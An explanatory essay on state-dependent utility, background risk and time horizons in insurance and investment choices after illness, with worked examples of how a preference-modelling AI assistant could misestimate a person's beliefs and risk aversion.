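Insurance choices depend on how likely a person thinks illness is and how much they would value money if they became ill. An observer who sees only the choices cannot separate the two, because more than one combination of beliefs and values would produce the same choices. Economists call this an identification problem.

Suppose the woman, while healthy, thinks she has a 20% chance of falling ill and would value money at 0.8 of its usual value if she did. Her neighbour has the same utility curve and the same wealth, but puts her own chance of illness at one in six and would value money equally in both states. The woman values a policy, or any other bet on her health, at

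0.2 × 0.8 × v(wealth if ill) + 0.8 × v(wealth if healthy)

The weights are 0.16 and 0.80, which add up to 0.96. Taking out this common factor gives

0.96 × [⅙ × v(wealth if ill) + ⅚ × v(wealth if healthy)]

The expression in brackets is the neighbour's valuation. Multiplying every option's value by 0.96 cannot change how the options rank, so the two women make the same choice whenever they face the same options. The direct badness of illness, ψ, doesn't change the ranking either, because it adds the same amount to each value.

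Many other combinations lead to the same choices:

| Believed chance of illness | Value of money when ill (φ) | Weight on illness : weight on health |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.18 : 0.90 = 1 : 5 |
| 16.7% | 1.0 | 0.167 : 0.833 = 1 : 5 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 : 0.80 = 1 : 5 |
| 33.3% | 0.4 | 0.133 : 0.667 = 1 : 5 |

More choices of the same kind would not help, because each depends only on the ratio in the last column. *State-dependent utility and decision theory* reaches this conclusion for what it calls games against nature, in which a person chooses between bets but cannot influence the outcome. Economists usually solve this by assuming that φ is the same in every state. Exactly one set of probabilities then fits the choices, but these are the person's real beliefs only if the assumption is true.

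The coin toss avoids this problem because everyone agrees on the odds of a fair coin, and the result is unrelated to her health.

### What a system gets wrong if it ignores the problem

Suppose an AI assistant sees the woman buy cover of 10.4 against the possible loss of 30. If it assumes that money is equally valuable to her in both states, it will infer that she puts her chance of illness at one in six. The risk estimated from medical records is 20%, so the assistant concludes that she underestimates the danger. If it has the authority to correct the supposed mistake, it will buy her full cover. But she believed the risk was 20%, and she chose less cover because she would have less use for money when ill.

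A system that used the right probability but still assumed that φ was 1 would make a different mistake. At a fair price, every risk-averse person whose φ is 1 buys full cover, so the system could explain the woman's partial cover only by supposing that she is indifferent to risk, or close to it, and that her choice was partly noise. It would infer a gamma near zero and might put her savings into investments that are much too risky for someone whose gamma is 1.

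Leive and Sun describe a similar error with savings. When money is worth more in good health, people sensibly spend more in the earlier, healthier years of retirement. A researcher who ignores this assumes that people spend unevenly because they don't much mind unevenness, and so underestimates their risk aversion.

New information can also show that a model is wrong. Suppose a reliable test raises the woman's chance of illness to 50%, her neighbour gets the same result, and insurers raise the price of cover to match. Both women believe the test, but the neighbour now buys full cover of 30, while the woman buys only 11.1 because she still wants 80% as much wealth when ill as when healthy. A system that had represented the woman by her neighbour's beliefs and values would have predicted her earlier choices perfectly but got this one badly wrong.

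Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, show that the same mistake can undermine incentives. They study a principal who designs a contract to influence the actions of another person, the agent. If the principal relies on the probabilities and utilities that the standard model implies, and these differ from the agent's own, the contract can lead the agent to act against the principal's interests. This can happen because the agent's actions affect which outcome occurs. An assistant that offered rewards for taking medication or attending check-ups would be in a similar position to the principal.

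### Data that can separate them

The most direct remedy is to ask the person how likely they think they are to become ill. If the woman says 20%, the system can divide the weights it inferred from her insurance by the corresponding probabilities and recover a φ of 0.8. This works only if she reports the belief that guides her choices. If she repeats a figure from her doctor but privately thinks illness is less likely, the difference between the two probabilities will distort the estimate of φ.

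A system can instead specify the probability and ask what she would do. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) develops a theory that uses preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution as the additional evidence. Brown and colleagues do this in their survey by telling every respondent that the chance of disability is 50%. A system could tell the woman and her neighbour apart by asking how much insurance they would buy at that probability, because their answers would be 11.1 and 30.

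According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 theory depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical distribution, so it does not guarantee a unique answer about what the person believes. The paper develops different assumptions that do guarantee one. A system could also ask about several probabilities and check whether the answers imply the same φ.

Actions that change the risk provide another kind of evidence. How much time or money the woman gives up to lower her chance of illness depends on how bad she expects illness to be and how much she thinks her effort will help. *State-dependent utility and decision theory* shows that such choices can identify beliefs when people have enough influence over what happens. When their influence is limited, the choices only narrow down the possible beliefs, and hypothetical questions are again necessary.

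A system also has to separate gamma from φ. In their 2009 review, Finkelstein and colleagues suggest looking at what people would pay for the last dollar of insurance cover, such as the removal of a \$1 deductible. An amount this small barely changes a person's wealth, so the curvature of their utility function has almost no effect on what they would pay. That payment equals the probability of illness multiplied by the relative marginal utility of money when ill. The system would still have to learn the probability some other way, and insurers rarely offer such a choice.

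Learning gamma first, from gambles unrelated to health, is easier for an AI assistant. Because φ cancels in such gambles, the assistant can estimate one gamma from choices the person made while healthy and another from choices made while ill, and compare them directly. It can then estimate φ from the person's insurance choices and stated chance of illness. If it reversed the order, a mistaken belief about the chance of illness or an unusual φ could distort its estimate of risk attitude.

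All the methods that ask healthy people to plan for illness require them to predict how useful money will be in a condition they may never have experienced. The woman might expect to lose interest in spending, then find that a taxi, a cleaner and a better chair make a great difference to her day. An estimate of φ from before her illness is a forecast, so an assistant should check it against what she needs and buys once she is ill.

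## Risks a person already carries

Illness often leaves people unsure how much they will earn and spend over the next year. Treatment might end early or drag on, and they might return to work or have to pay for care. Economists call such a risk a background risk if the person already carries it and cannot avoid it, and if it is independent of the choice at hand. A background risk could explain why the woman refused the coin toss even if the curvature of her utility function did not change.

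### How a background risk changes her answer

Let ε (epsilon) be the background risk, a random amount that adds to or subtracts from a person's wealth w. Someone with the utility function u who carries this risk chooses as if they had a different function:

v(w) = E[u(w + ε)]

E is the average over all possible values of ε, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call v the derived utility function. The original function u represents the person's attitude to risk, and v describes how they behave while they carry ε.

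Suppose the woman's utility is logarithmic both before and after her illness. She still expects to have 100 after paying for her care, but her costs are equally likely to be 50 higher or 50 lower than she expects, regardless of the toss. If she declines the toss, she ends up with 150 or 50, which is worth as much to her as a certain 86.6. If she accepts, she faces four equally likely results, 200, 120, 100 and 20, which are worth as much to her as a certain 83.2. She therefore declines, although her utility function has not changed.

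If her costs turn out low, she has 150, and the toss raises the value of her position to 154.9. If her costs turn out high, she has 50, and the toss lowers it to 44.7. The loss of 5.3 is only slightly larger than the gain of 4.9, but it matters much more to her because logarithmic utility is much steeper at low wealth.

For an observer who doesn't know about her costs, she looks like a more risk-averse person. With logarithmic utility and a background risk of ±s, the gamma of her derived utility function is

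γ = (w² + s²) / (w² − s²)

At a wealth of 100, a risk of ±50 raises her gamma from 1 to 1.67. The effect grows roughly with the square of the risk, so ±10 raises it only to 1.02. She would still accept the toss if her costs could vary by ±30, but would start to refuse it at about ±37.

### When background risk makes people more cautious

Expected utility theory does not guarantee that a background risk makes people more cautious. Suppose the woman needs 100 to keep her house, and each thousand above that is worth half as much to her as each thousand below it. Without a background risk, she refuses the toss because it would put the house at risk. Accepting has an average utility of 97.5, compared with 100 for declining. With a background risk of ±50, accepting has an average utility of 95, compared with 87.5 for declining, so she accepts. Declining no longer ensures that she keeps the house,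 and winning the toss would let her keep it if her costs turned out high.

Economists have therefore looked for the conditions that rule out such cases. Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, define a utility function as risk vulnerable if adding any unfair background risk makes a risk-averse person behave in a more risk-averse way towards every other independent risk. "Unfair" here includes risks with an average of zero. In symbols, whenever E[ε] ≤ 0,

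−v″(w) / v′(w) ≥ −u″(w) / u′(w)

at every level of wealth. Each side is a coefficient of absolute risk aversion, which is gamma divided by wealth and measures aversion to gambles of a fixed size in money. Gollier and Pratt show that the condition is equivalent to a simpler one: an unfair risk can never make an undesirable independent risk desirable.

John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser had proposed a stronger condition in 1987. Utility is proper if two independent risks that are each undesirable alone are always undesirable together. More exactly, if a person would turn down ε and would also turn down another risk x, they must still turn down x while carrying ε:

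if E[u(w + ε)] ≤ u(w) and E[u(w + x)] ≤ u(w), then E[u(w + ε + x)] ≤ E[u(w + ε)]

*Standard Risk Aversion* (Kimball, 1993) defines a still stronger condition. A utility function u is standard if every background risk ε that makes a small loss of wealth more painful also makes any undesirable, independent risk more painful. "More painful" means that the loss or risk reduces expected utility by more than it would without ε. For a small loss from wealth w, this happens when E[u′(w + ε)] ≥ u′(w).

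Every standard utility function is proper, and every proper one is risk vulnerable. The conditions differ in how many background risks they cover, as the woman's logarithmic utility shows:

| Condition | Background risks it covers | Example at wealth of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk vulnerable | Those with an average of zero or less | Even chance of +50 or −50 |
| Proper | Also those with a positive average that she would turn down | Even chance of +35 or −30 |
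| Standard | Also those she would accept, if they make a small loss more painful | Even chance of +50 or −30 |

The last example is the coin toss itself. She likes the toss when she carries no other risk, but committing to it would make her more reluctant to take on a risk that she already disliked.

Kimball's condition is the strictest of the three but also the easiest to check. If utility rises with wealth and is concave, the condition holds exactly when absolute risk aversion, r = −u″/u′, and absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, both fall as wealth rises. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes a person want to save. For any positive gamma, the two measures are γ/w and (γ + 1)/w (1/w and 2/w for logarithmic utility), both of which fall as wealth rises. All the curves in the gamma family therefore predict more caution under background risk. For curves that fail Kimball's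 test, Gollier and Pratt offer a weaker one, which requires r to fall with wealth and satisfy r″ ≥ r′r.

The effect vanishes for exponential utility, u(w) = −exp(−aw), the other common family of curves. Here

v(w) = E[exp(−aε)] × u(w)

so the background risk only multiplies utility by a constant, just as a scale effect of illness does, and the constant cancels from every comparison. If a is 0.01, the woman's gamma at a wealth of 100 is again 1, and she values the toss at 102.2. Adding a risk of ±50 lowers the value of accepting and declining by the same amount, so she still accepts. A developer who chose exponential utility for convenience would have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that background risks never affect anyone's choices.

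### Risks that scale with wealth, and other theories of choice

The examples so far add a fixed amount to wealth or subtract one from it. Inflation, exchange rates and tax rates instead multiply whatever the person has. Suppose the woman's wealth will be multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5. If she declines the toss, she ends up with 150 or 50, as before. If she accepts, the four possible results are now 225, 105, 75 and 35. These are worth 88.7, more than the 86.6 that declining is worth, so she accepts. Hinck, Peter and Steinorth (2021), in *How does multiplicative background risk affect risk taking?*, show that a risk of this kind never changes the choices of someone whose gamma is the same at every level of wealth. A system therefore needs to record both that her finances are uncertain by 50 and whether that uncertainty would shrink if she lost money.

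Hinck and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people divided €8 between a safe asset and a risky one, with and without a random multiplier on the result. When the multiplier was equally likely to be 1.4 or 0.6, people took about as much risk as without it. When it was usually 1.2 but had a 20% chance of being 0.2, they took about 10% more risk. Both multipliers had the same average and variance, so the difference came from the small chance of a very bad result.

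Rank-dependent utility, the family of theories that includes Buchak's risk function, best predicted these choices. In such theories, the effect of a background risk depends on whether the person treats their risks as one gamble or evaluates them in stages. Without a background risk, the woman with linear utility and squared chances values the toss at 90 and refuses it. If she merges the toss with a background risk of ±50 into one gamble with four results, accepting and declining are both worth 75, so the background risk makes her more willing to take the toss, to the point of indifference. If she first values each result of the toss with the background risk included, and then evaluates the toss using those values, accepting is worth 65 and declining 75, so she still refuses by the same difference of 10 as without the background risk.

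Freeman (2017), in *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility*, proves that when a person evaluates risks in stages, background risk raises their risk aversion whenever their utility curve is risk vulnerable. A model that represents caution with a risk function therefore has to specify how the person combines their risks, which is hard to observe.

### Whether people behave this way

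Surveys mostly support the prediction. Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella (2008) found that absolute risk aversion in a survey of Italian households was higher among people with more uncertain incomes. They judged income uncertainty by how much GDP per head had varied over time in each person's province. But they compared different people at one time, and provinces with less stable economies may differ in other ways that make people cautious.

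In *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population*, Bacon, Conte and Moffatt (2019) avoided this problem by following the same people over time in the German Socio-Economic Panel. They matched each person's answers to the volatility of the German stock market in the month before the interview. When volatility was high, people reported being less willing to take risks and invested less in a hypothetical lottery. They controlled for the level of share prices, so the result does not simply reflect lost wealth. However, volatility in any month is the same for everyone in Germany, so anything else that made the country more cautious during the 2008 financial crisis could look like an effect of background risk.

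Experiments can assign a background risk directly. In *Are People Risk Vulnerable?*, Beaud and Willinger (2015) had each participant divide money between a safe asset and a risky one twice, once with a zero-average background risk and once without. Under the background risk, 47% put less into the risky asset, 34% put in the same amount, and 19% put in more. Beaud and Willinger count the first two groups as risk vulnerable, for a total of 81%. Among people who changed their investment, about seven in ten became more cautious.

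Leder, Chapkovski and colleagues (2024), in *Background uncertainty does not increase risk aversion in decision making*, ran four experiments with 863 people to test whether carrying one risk makes people less willing to take another. In the first, 85 students chose between sure amounts and lotteries while a wheel of fortune spun to decide whether they would keep €10. A control group received €5 for certain. Compared with that group, the odds of choosing the lottery were 43% lower when students could see that the wheel gave them an even chance, although this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The odds were 62% lower when a screen hid most of the wheel, so that students did not know their chance of keeping the money. The second experiment, in which 101 people inflated a virtual balloon that might burst, found no effect. The third found an effect on only one of four measures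 of risk-taking. The fourth and largest, with 492 people, found none on any of its three measures.

Pooling all four experiments gives a small shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards caution (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.18). Leder and colleagues treat the pooled figure as exploratory because several comparisons share a control group. Their title is therefore stronger than their data, which are consistent with a small effect. They also point out that participants could not lose their own money and that the background risks in the later experiments may have been too weak.

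People may take less risk when they don't know the odds of a risk they already carry. In *Ambiguity Vulnerability*, Akbari, Alladi and colleagues (2023) gave 471 people \$100 and let them invest any part of it, with an even chance of tripling or losing the amount invested. The participants also had a background income of \$200 or nothing, depending on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. They invested 11% less when they did not know how many chips of each colour were in the bag than when they knew the colours were equally common.

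Expected utility theory has difficulty explaining this result. Participants chose their own winning colour, so anyone who thought blue was unlikely could have picked red. They seem to have disliked not knowing the odds, apart from any effect of the odds themselves. The finding matters for people who are ill, since few know the probability that their care will cost 50 more than they expect.

Before participants invested, Akbari and colleagues also asked them to think for at least 30 seconds about the main source of stress in their lives. People who named money or job security invested less than people who named other sources, such as relationships or health. Participants were not randomly assigned their worries, so those with financial stress may have invested less because they were poorer. Still, the comparison suggests that illness affects financial choices less through worry about health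 than through worry about money.

In another online experiment, reported in *The effect of additional background risk on mixed risk behavior*, Mussio and de Oliveira found that participants made more risk-averse choices after background risk increased.

The stakes in these experiments were much smaller than those in the woman's situation. A risk of losing €10 should have almost no effect on someone who has €100,000 and takes all of it into account. Hinck and colleagues cite evidence that people consider very little of their outside wealth in such decisions, which may explain why experiments find any effect. A weak effect in the laboratory therefore does not show that a risk of ±50,000 would have a weak effect at home.

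Banks and colleagues' comparison of welfare systems does not support the idea that uncertain medical bills are the main reason sick people become cautious, but such bills could still make a person with large uninsured costs much more cautious.

### Storing the risk or storing the caution

A developer can represent the woman's refusal in two ways. The preference model can store her underlying utility function u and her background risk ε separately and calculate v when making a prediction. Or it can fit a new gamma to her recent choices and store only that, in effect treating v as her utility function.

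The second method is simpler, and it can work well while her circumstances stay the same. Facing the same uncertain costs either way, she values the toss as much as a sure 97.1. A person with no background risk who valued it at 97.1 would have a gamma of about 1.75. A system would infer this gamma for her if it knew nothing about her costs and saw enough of her choices to measure her valuation.

The table compares the two methods, along with a system that mistakenly combines them. It gives the smallest win for which each predicts that she would risk losing 30 on a fair coin:

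| What the model stores | While she carries the risk | After she insures against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma 1 and the background risk (correct) | 61 | 43 |
| Gamma 1.75 only | 63 | 63 |
| Gamma 1.75 and the background risk | 378 | 63 |

The bottom row counts the same risk twice. The gamma of 1.75 already includes the caution that her uncertain costs produce, and the model then adds those costs again. It therefore predicts that she would turn down an even chance of winning 300 or losing 30, a gamble she would gladly accept. This mistake is easy to make when one part of a system learns risk aversion from choices and another part, such as a retirement planner, simulates future medical bills. Each part may be reasonable alone, and the planner's advice will look prudent.

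The other error appears when the risk goes away. Suppose the woman buys fairly priced insurance that fixes her costs at their expected level. She again has 100 for certain and would accept any win above 43, so she would accept the original toss. A model that stored only her caution would still set her minimum win at 63 and predict that she will refuse. If an assistant used this prediction to decide which offers to show her, it would never show her the toss and would get no evidence that the prediction was wrong. The model would make the same error if her treatment ended and the final bill removed the uncertainty.

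A single gamma can also fail when the stakes change, even if the background risk stays the same. The woman would not risk 50 on the coin for any prize, because losing the toss and facing high costs would leave her with nothing. The model with a gamma of 1.75 and no background risk predicts that she would take the bet for any win above 360. Her derived utility bends much more sharply at low wealth than at high wealth, with a gamma of 3.1 at 70 and 1.25 at 150.

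Storing u and ε separately avoids these errors if the system includes the risk both when it estimates gamma and when it makes predictions. If it fits E[u(w + ε)] to the choices she makes while ill, it recovers a gamma of 1, the same value as before. The separate record also lets an assistant suggest a remedy. She would pay up to 13.4 to remove the uncertainty, so an assistant could look for insurance instead of concluding that she has become cautious and moving her savings into safer assets.

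### When a system does not know all the risks

An obvious objection is that no system knows every risk a person carries. The woman might be worried about her husband's job, a lawsuit or a brother who owes her money, and she may not want to tell an assistant about any of them. If so, the "underlying" utility function that the system stores is another derived function, shaped by the risks the system missed. On this view, the separate record looks more precise than it is.

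The separation is never complete, as the objection says, but an incomplete one is still useful. Because the effect grows with the square of the risk, a few large risks usually account for most of it. An overlooked risk of ±10 would change the woman's gamma by only 0.02, compared with 0.67 for her medical costs. Many small risks can add up, however, and 25 independent risks of ±10 have the same variance as one of ±50. Any risks the system misses become part of the estimated gamma, as they would have if it had stored only her caution. But it can still remove the known risks when they end, which will leave a smaller error than if it had recorded none of them.

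The system needs to attach to each gamma a list of the risks it assumed when estimating it. A gamma estimated with medical costs on the list should be used only in calculations that include those costs for as long as they last. The list also makes the estimate easier to correct if the woman later mentions a risk the system missed.

Recording a risk that she does not carry is more dangerous. Suppose the assistant reads about her diagnosis and assumes costs of ±50, when her insurance already covers them. It will then calculate that only someone with a gamma below about 0.80 would accept the toss, when the true threshold is 1.34. If she accepts, it will conclude that she is bolder than she may really be. A diagnosis alone therefore does not justify adding a background risk. The assistant should also check what her policy covers and what she expects to pay herself. Until it has, it should keep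 both explanations of her refusal open: a gamma of about 1 with the risk, or about 1.75 without it. The two predict similar answers to the coin toss but different answers about insurance.

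## Preferences conditioned on remaining time

A person's remaining horizon is the time they have left, or believe they have left, in which outcomes can matter to them or be made good. A serious illness can shorten it by reducing how long they expect to live or work, or how long they can wait for an investment to recover. A preference model should not automatically raise its estimate of gamma as this horizon shrinks. In the standard model of lifetime investment, a shorter horizon does not by itself call for less risk, although popular financial advice says it does because people with less time have fewer years to make up a loss. When the gamble is with survival, many people with little time left prefer the riskier option.

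### Four meanings of "horizon"

"Remaining time" can refer to a person's age, the number of years until they need their money, their actual life expectancy, or their own estimate of how long they will live. Illness can change some of these without changing others. Suppose a woman of 55 learns that she has a slow-growing cancer. Her age is the same, but she may have to stop work and start drawing on her savings ten years early. Her life expectancy might fall from 30 years to 15, while she believes she has five.

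Age is the easiest of the four to record, but it is only a rough guide to the others. Spaenjers and Spira (2013), in *Expected Horizon and Household Finance*, used surveys of 28,464 American households that asked people what age they expected to reach. Among 45-year-olds, the middle half of the answers implied between 30 and 45 more years of life. Age, sex, income, wealth, health and survey year together left about a third of the variation in expected horizons unexplained.

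Survey respondents expected, on average, to live 2.3 years longer than life tables predicted. Some of this gap may not be error, because the survey left out people in institutions and respondents may have expected lifespans to keep rising. The University of St.Gallen's *Life expectancy and retirement planning* (2026) reports that younger Europeans underestimate their chances of reaching a given age, while older Europeans overestimate theirs. One explanation is that a new illness surprises younger people more, so they change their estimate more. People also give too much weight to their mental health, relative to its effect on mortality, and too little to smoking, drinking and exercise.

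Even biased estimates contain useful information. Researchers at St. Gallen found that people's own estimates improved predictions of mortality even when the model already included extensive health data. Very low and very high estimates were the most informative, and those near 50% were much less so. A system can therefore use the woman's estimate to help predict what she will choose, since she acts on what she believes, and can combine it with her medical records to forecast how long she will actually need her money.

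Liu, James and Sun (2023) found in *Financial planning time horizon and end-of-life mortality expectations* that older Americans' planning horizons depend strongly on how long they expect to live, and shift when their health, wealth, marital status or retirement status changes.

The link with investment is weaker. Households that owned shares held an average of 49% of their financial assets in them. Spaenjers and Spira found that this proportion was highest for people who expected to live about 38 more years. It was 3.6 percentage points lower for people who expected to live one more year, and it was also lower for people with very long horizons. Horizons taken from life tables were not clearly related to shareholding, which suggests that people's own beliefs matter more.

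These results compare different people, so something else might affect both their expected lifespan and their investments. To address this, Spaenjers and Spira used a second survey to predict people's horizons from how long their parents had lived. The pattern was similar, with a peak at 35 years. But part of the effect may come from how many working years people have left. When the researchers included both this horizon and years until retirement for full-time workers, only years until retirement had a statistically significant effect.

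### Why less time need not mean less risk

In 1969 the economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson published companion papers on lifetime investing, showing that, under certain conditions, an investor's time horizon makes no difference to how risky their portfolio should be. According to The Economist's *Robert Merton and the effect of time on portfolio choice* (2019), folk wisdom at the time held that young people should own riskier portfolios because shares become less risky over time.

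Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, assumes that gamma is the same at every level of wealth, that past price changes do not help predict future ones, and that all income comes from investments. The investor can move money between a safe asset and a risky one at any time. The best share of wealth to put in the risky asset is

share at risk = (α − r) / (γσ²)

where α is the average return on the risky asset, r is the safe return and σ² is the variance of the risky return. If shares return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%, an investor with a gamma of 2 should put 0.04 / (2 × 0.04), or 50%, in shares. The formula does not contain the number of years left, so this is the right share for someone with two years to live and for someone with 40.

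The amount an investor can spend depends on the total return, which becomes less predictable over time even though good and bad years tend to cancel out. Over 25 years, the standard deviation of the average annual return falls from 20% to 4%, but that of the total return (measured in logarithms) rises to 100%. *Horizon Length and Portfolio Risk* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2002) recounts that Samuelson attributed the popular argument that risk cancels out over time to a misunderstanding of the law of large numbers.

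The result can be shown by working backwards. In her last year, an investor with a gamma of 2 puts half her wealth in shares, however much she has. The expected utility she can achieve from any amount of wealth is therefore her ordinary utility of that amount multiplied by a constant. A year earlier, she maximises this multiple of her ordinary utility. The constant doesn't affect which choice is best, so she again puts half in shares. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Remaining time scales her utility, like a change in health that makes all money less useful in the same proportion.

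The time an investor has left does affect how quickly she should spend. In the simplest case, where utility is logarithmic and she cares equally about spending now and later, Merton's rule is to spend at a yearly rate equal to her current wealth divided by the number of years left. With 100, she would start by spending 20 a year if she expected to live five years, and 6.7 a year if she expected to live 15. If she expected five but lived 15, she could run out of money ten years too early. Her mistake would not affect the share of her wealth she put at risk.

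The St.Gallen researchers also found that particularly pessimistic people underestimate their chances of survival and invest more cautiously. Under Merton's assumptions, their shorter expected horizon cannot explain this caution, but pessimism about returns could. A system that attributed the caution to their horizon might wrongly predict that they would take more investment risk after good news about their health.

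### When future earnings run out

Merton's result leaves out the wages that most people of working age still expect to earn. Suppose the woman's gamma is 2 before and after her illness. Before the illness, she has 100 in savings and is certain to earn another 100 before she retires. The coin toss would leave her with a total of 250 or 170, which she values as much as a certain 202.4. She would have only 200 if she declined, so she accepts.

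Illness then ends her career, leaving her with only her savings of 100. The toss is now worth 95.5 to her, so she refuses it, although her gamma and her savings have not changed.

With a gamma of 2, she accepts the toss whenever her savings and future earnings total more than 150. Suppose she had expected to earn 10 a year for ten years and to spend each year's pay that year, so that her savings stayed at 100. Even if she had stayed well, she would have started refusing the toss once she had fewer than five working years left, and her illness makes this change happen sooner.

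A system that recorded only her savings would misread what happened. Before her illness, the toss raises the value of her position by 2.4, so relative to her savings it seems to be worth 102.4. To someone with a gamma of 1 and no future earnings, it would be worth 102.5. The system would therefore estimate that her gamma was about 1 before the illness and 2 afterwards. If w is her savings and H is the value of her future earnings, the gamma she appears to have is

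apparent γ = γ × w / (w + H)

which is 2 × 100/200 = 1 while she expects to earn another 100, and 2 once she does not.

The same reasoning can justify the popular advice about shares. If she should put half her total wealth at risk, she should have all 100 of her savings in shares while her future earnings bring her total to 200. Once those earnings are gone, she should have only 50 in shares.

This assumes that her earnings are safe. Gollier and Zeckhauser point out that a young person's later wages are further away and so probably less certain, and this background risk can make the young more cautious. Spaenjers and Spira cite work by Benzoni and colleagues in which wages and share dividends move together in the long run. Young workers then already carry much of the risk of owning shares, so the best proportion of a portfolio to hold in shares is highest mid-career.

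In *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model*, Bodie, Merton and Samuelson (1992) show that someone who can work more or retire later has reason to take more investment risk, because extra work can make up for losses.

Even a little flexibility can change the woman's answer. Suppose she has 100 and no planned earnings, but could take on extra work if she lost the toss. With a gamma of 2, an even chance of 150 or 75 is worth exactly 100 to her, so she would accept if the work could recover more than 5 of the 30 she had lost, after allowing for the effort. If illness made the extra work impossible, she would refuse. Her bank records would not show this change, so an assistant would have to ask whether she could still return to work.

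### Other utility curves and predictable returns

The Samuelson and Merton result also depends on the shape of the utility function. Gollier and Zeckhauser compare two investors who have the same utility function and wealth, except that one invests for two periods and the other for only one. The comparison depends on absolute risk tolerance, which is the inverse of absolute risk aversion:

T(w) = −u′(w) / u″(w)

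For the gamma family, T is w/γ, a straight line. Gollier and Zeckhauser first assume that interest rates are zero and that investors can bet separately on every possible event and spend everything at the end. Under these assumptions, an investor with more time takes more risk if T curves upwards, less if it curves downwards, and the same amount if it is straight.

An investor's risk tolerance today is a weighted average of what it will be at each level of wealth they might have tomorrow. If risk tolerance curves upwards as a function of wealth, this average is higher than the risk tolerance of an investor with the same wealth and only one period left. For example, with the utility function w + log w and a wealth of 5, an investor with one period left has a risk tolerance of 30. An investor who will have another chance to invest, in an asset that is equally likely to lose everything or triple,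 has a risk tolerance of 64.1.

Nobody has established which way T curves for most people. Richer households own disproportionately more shares, which suggests that T curves upwards, but this pattern could have other causes, such as the fixed costs of investing. If T curves downwards, people are also risk vulnerable, meaning that background risks make them more cautious. In a simpler market with one safe asset and one risky asset, an upward curve is not enough to ensure that people with more time take more risk.

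The need to pay for necessities can reverse the effect of time, so that a person with less time left is more willing to take a risk. Suppose the woman needs 5 a year for necessities, there is no interest, and her utility depends on the logarithm of what remains after she sets this money aside. With ten years left, she sets aside 50 of her 100 and refuses the toss. With four years left, she sets aside only 20 and accepts it.

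Suppose instead that she needs a single payment of 40 at the end of her life, and savings earn 3% a year. With 20 years left, she can set aside about 22 and let it grow, so she accepts the toss. With two years left, she has to set aside nearly 38, so she refuses. Having less time makes her more cautious in this case, although the utility function has the same form. A model therefore has to represent when she will need to pay for things as well as how long she will live.

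The direction can also depend on the pattern of investment returns. Gollier and Zeckhauser report that if bad years for shares tend to be followed by good ones, a longer horizon justifies more risk for people whose gamma is constant and above 1. The evidence on how people invest at different ages is mixed. In an Italian survey that Gollier and Zeckhauser cite, the youngest people held the smallest proportion of risky assets, and the proportion peaked at age 61.

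### Money a person may not live to use

What happens to people's money after they die can also affect how much risk they take. Merton assumed that people value a bequest with the same kind of utility curve as their own spending, and noted that other kinds would make the best decisions depend on age. If q is the probability that the woman dies before she can use her money, she values wealth at

(1 − q) × u(w) + q × B(w)

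where B is how much she values leaving that amount behind. If she does not care what happens to it, B is zero and 1 − q only multiplies her utility. The toss is then worth 95.5 to her whether q is 5% or 90%, so she refuses it in both cases.

Suppose instead that she will leave her money to a large charity, and that each extra thousand it receives is worth as much to her as an extra thousand of her own at her current wealth. B is then a straight line, so she would rather leave an average of 110 than leave 100. With a gamma of 2 for her own spending, she accepts the toss once q exceeds about 32%. But if the money is for housing a disabled son, B might curve more sharply than u, and a higher chance of dying would make her more cautious.

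Spaenjers and Spira found some evidence that the proportion of assets held in shares varies less with horizon in households with children. The gap between the highest and lowest predicted proportions across horizons was more than three times as large for households without children as for those with them. This fits the idea that parents invest partly for their children's lifetimes, although having children is only a rough sign that someone wants to leave a bequest.

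A high chance of dying can also make people willing to pay more to survive. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect. Someone who will probably die whatever they do is unlikely to live to use the money they spend on treatment, so spending it reduces their expected utility less.

In their example, a person has wealth of 50. Utility is log(w) if they die and 10 + 5 log(w) if they live, so money matters five times as much in life. They would pay 15.7 to reduce their risk of death from 25% to 18.75%. The same utility function gives the most they would pay for an equal reduction from other starting points:

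| Change in risk of death | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|
| From 6.25% to 0% | 13.7 |
| From 25% to 18.75% | 15.7 |
| From 100% to 93.75% | 36.1 |

Someone certain to die without treatment would pay nearly three-quarters of their wealth for about a one-in-16 chance of survival. The utility function is the same in every row, and it is risk-averse about money whether the person lives or dies. A system that observed such a purchase might wrongly conclude that illness had made the person fond of long shots.

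The effect is weaker, and can reverse, for people whose families would need the money after their death. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) also points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there are no annuities or life insurance, which would let people move money between the outcome where they live and the one where they die.

*Patients Value Metastatic Cancer Therapy More Highly Than Is Typically Shown Through Traditional Estimates* (Seabury, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) used terminally ill patients' treatment choices to estimate that they valued therapy at 23 times its cost, on average. This is consistent with the dead-anyway effect, but patients might also value the extra time itself very highly.

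### Gambles with survival

Studies of financial choices after illness suggest a small average shift towards caution, if any, but most patients in several studies chose the riskier option when the gamble was with survival. In *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*, Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012) surveyed 150 people being treated for cancer. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Issues in Cancer Care* (2012), 77% preferred a "hopeful gamble", with an even chance of three more years or no extra survival, to a "safe bet" of 18 months. Both options average 18 months, so anyone who disliked variation in survival time would choose the safe bet. Lakdawalla suggests that people with a short life expectancy may have less to lose.

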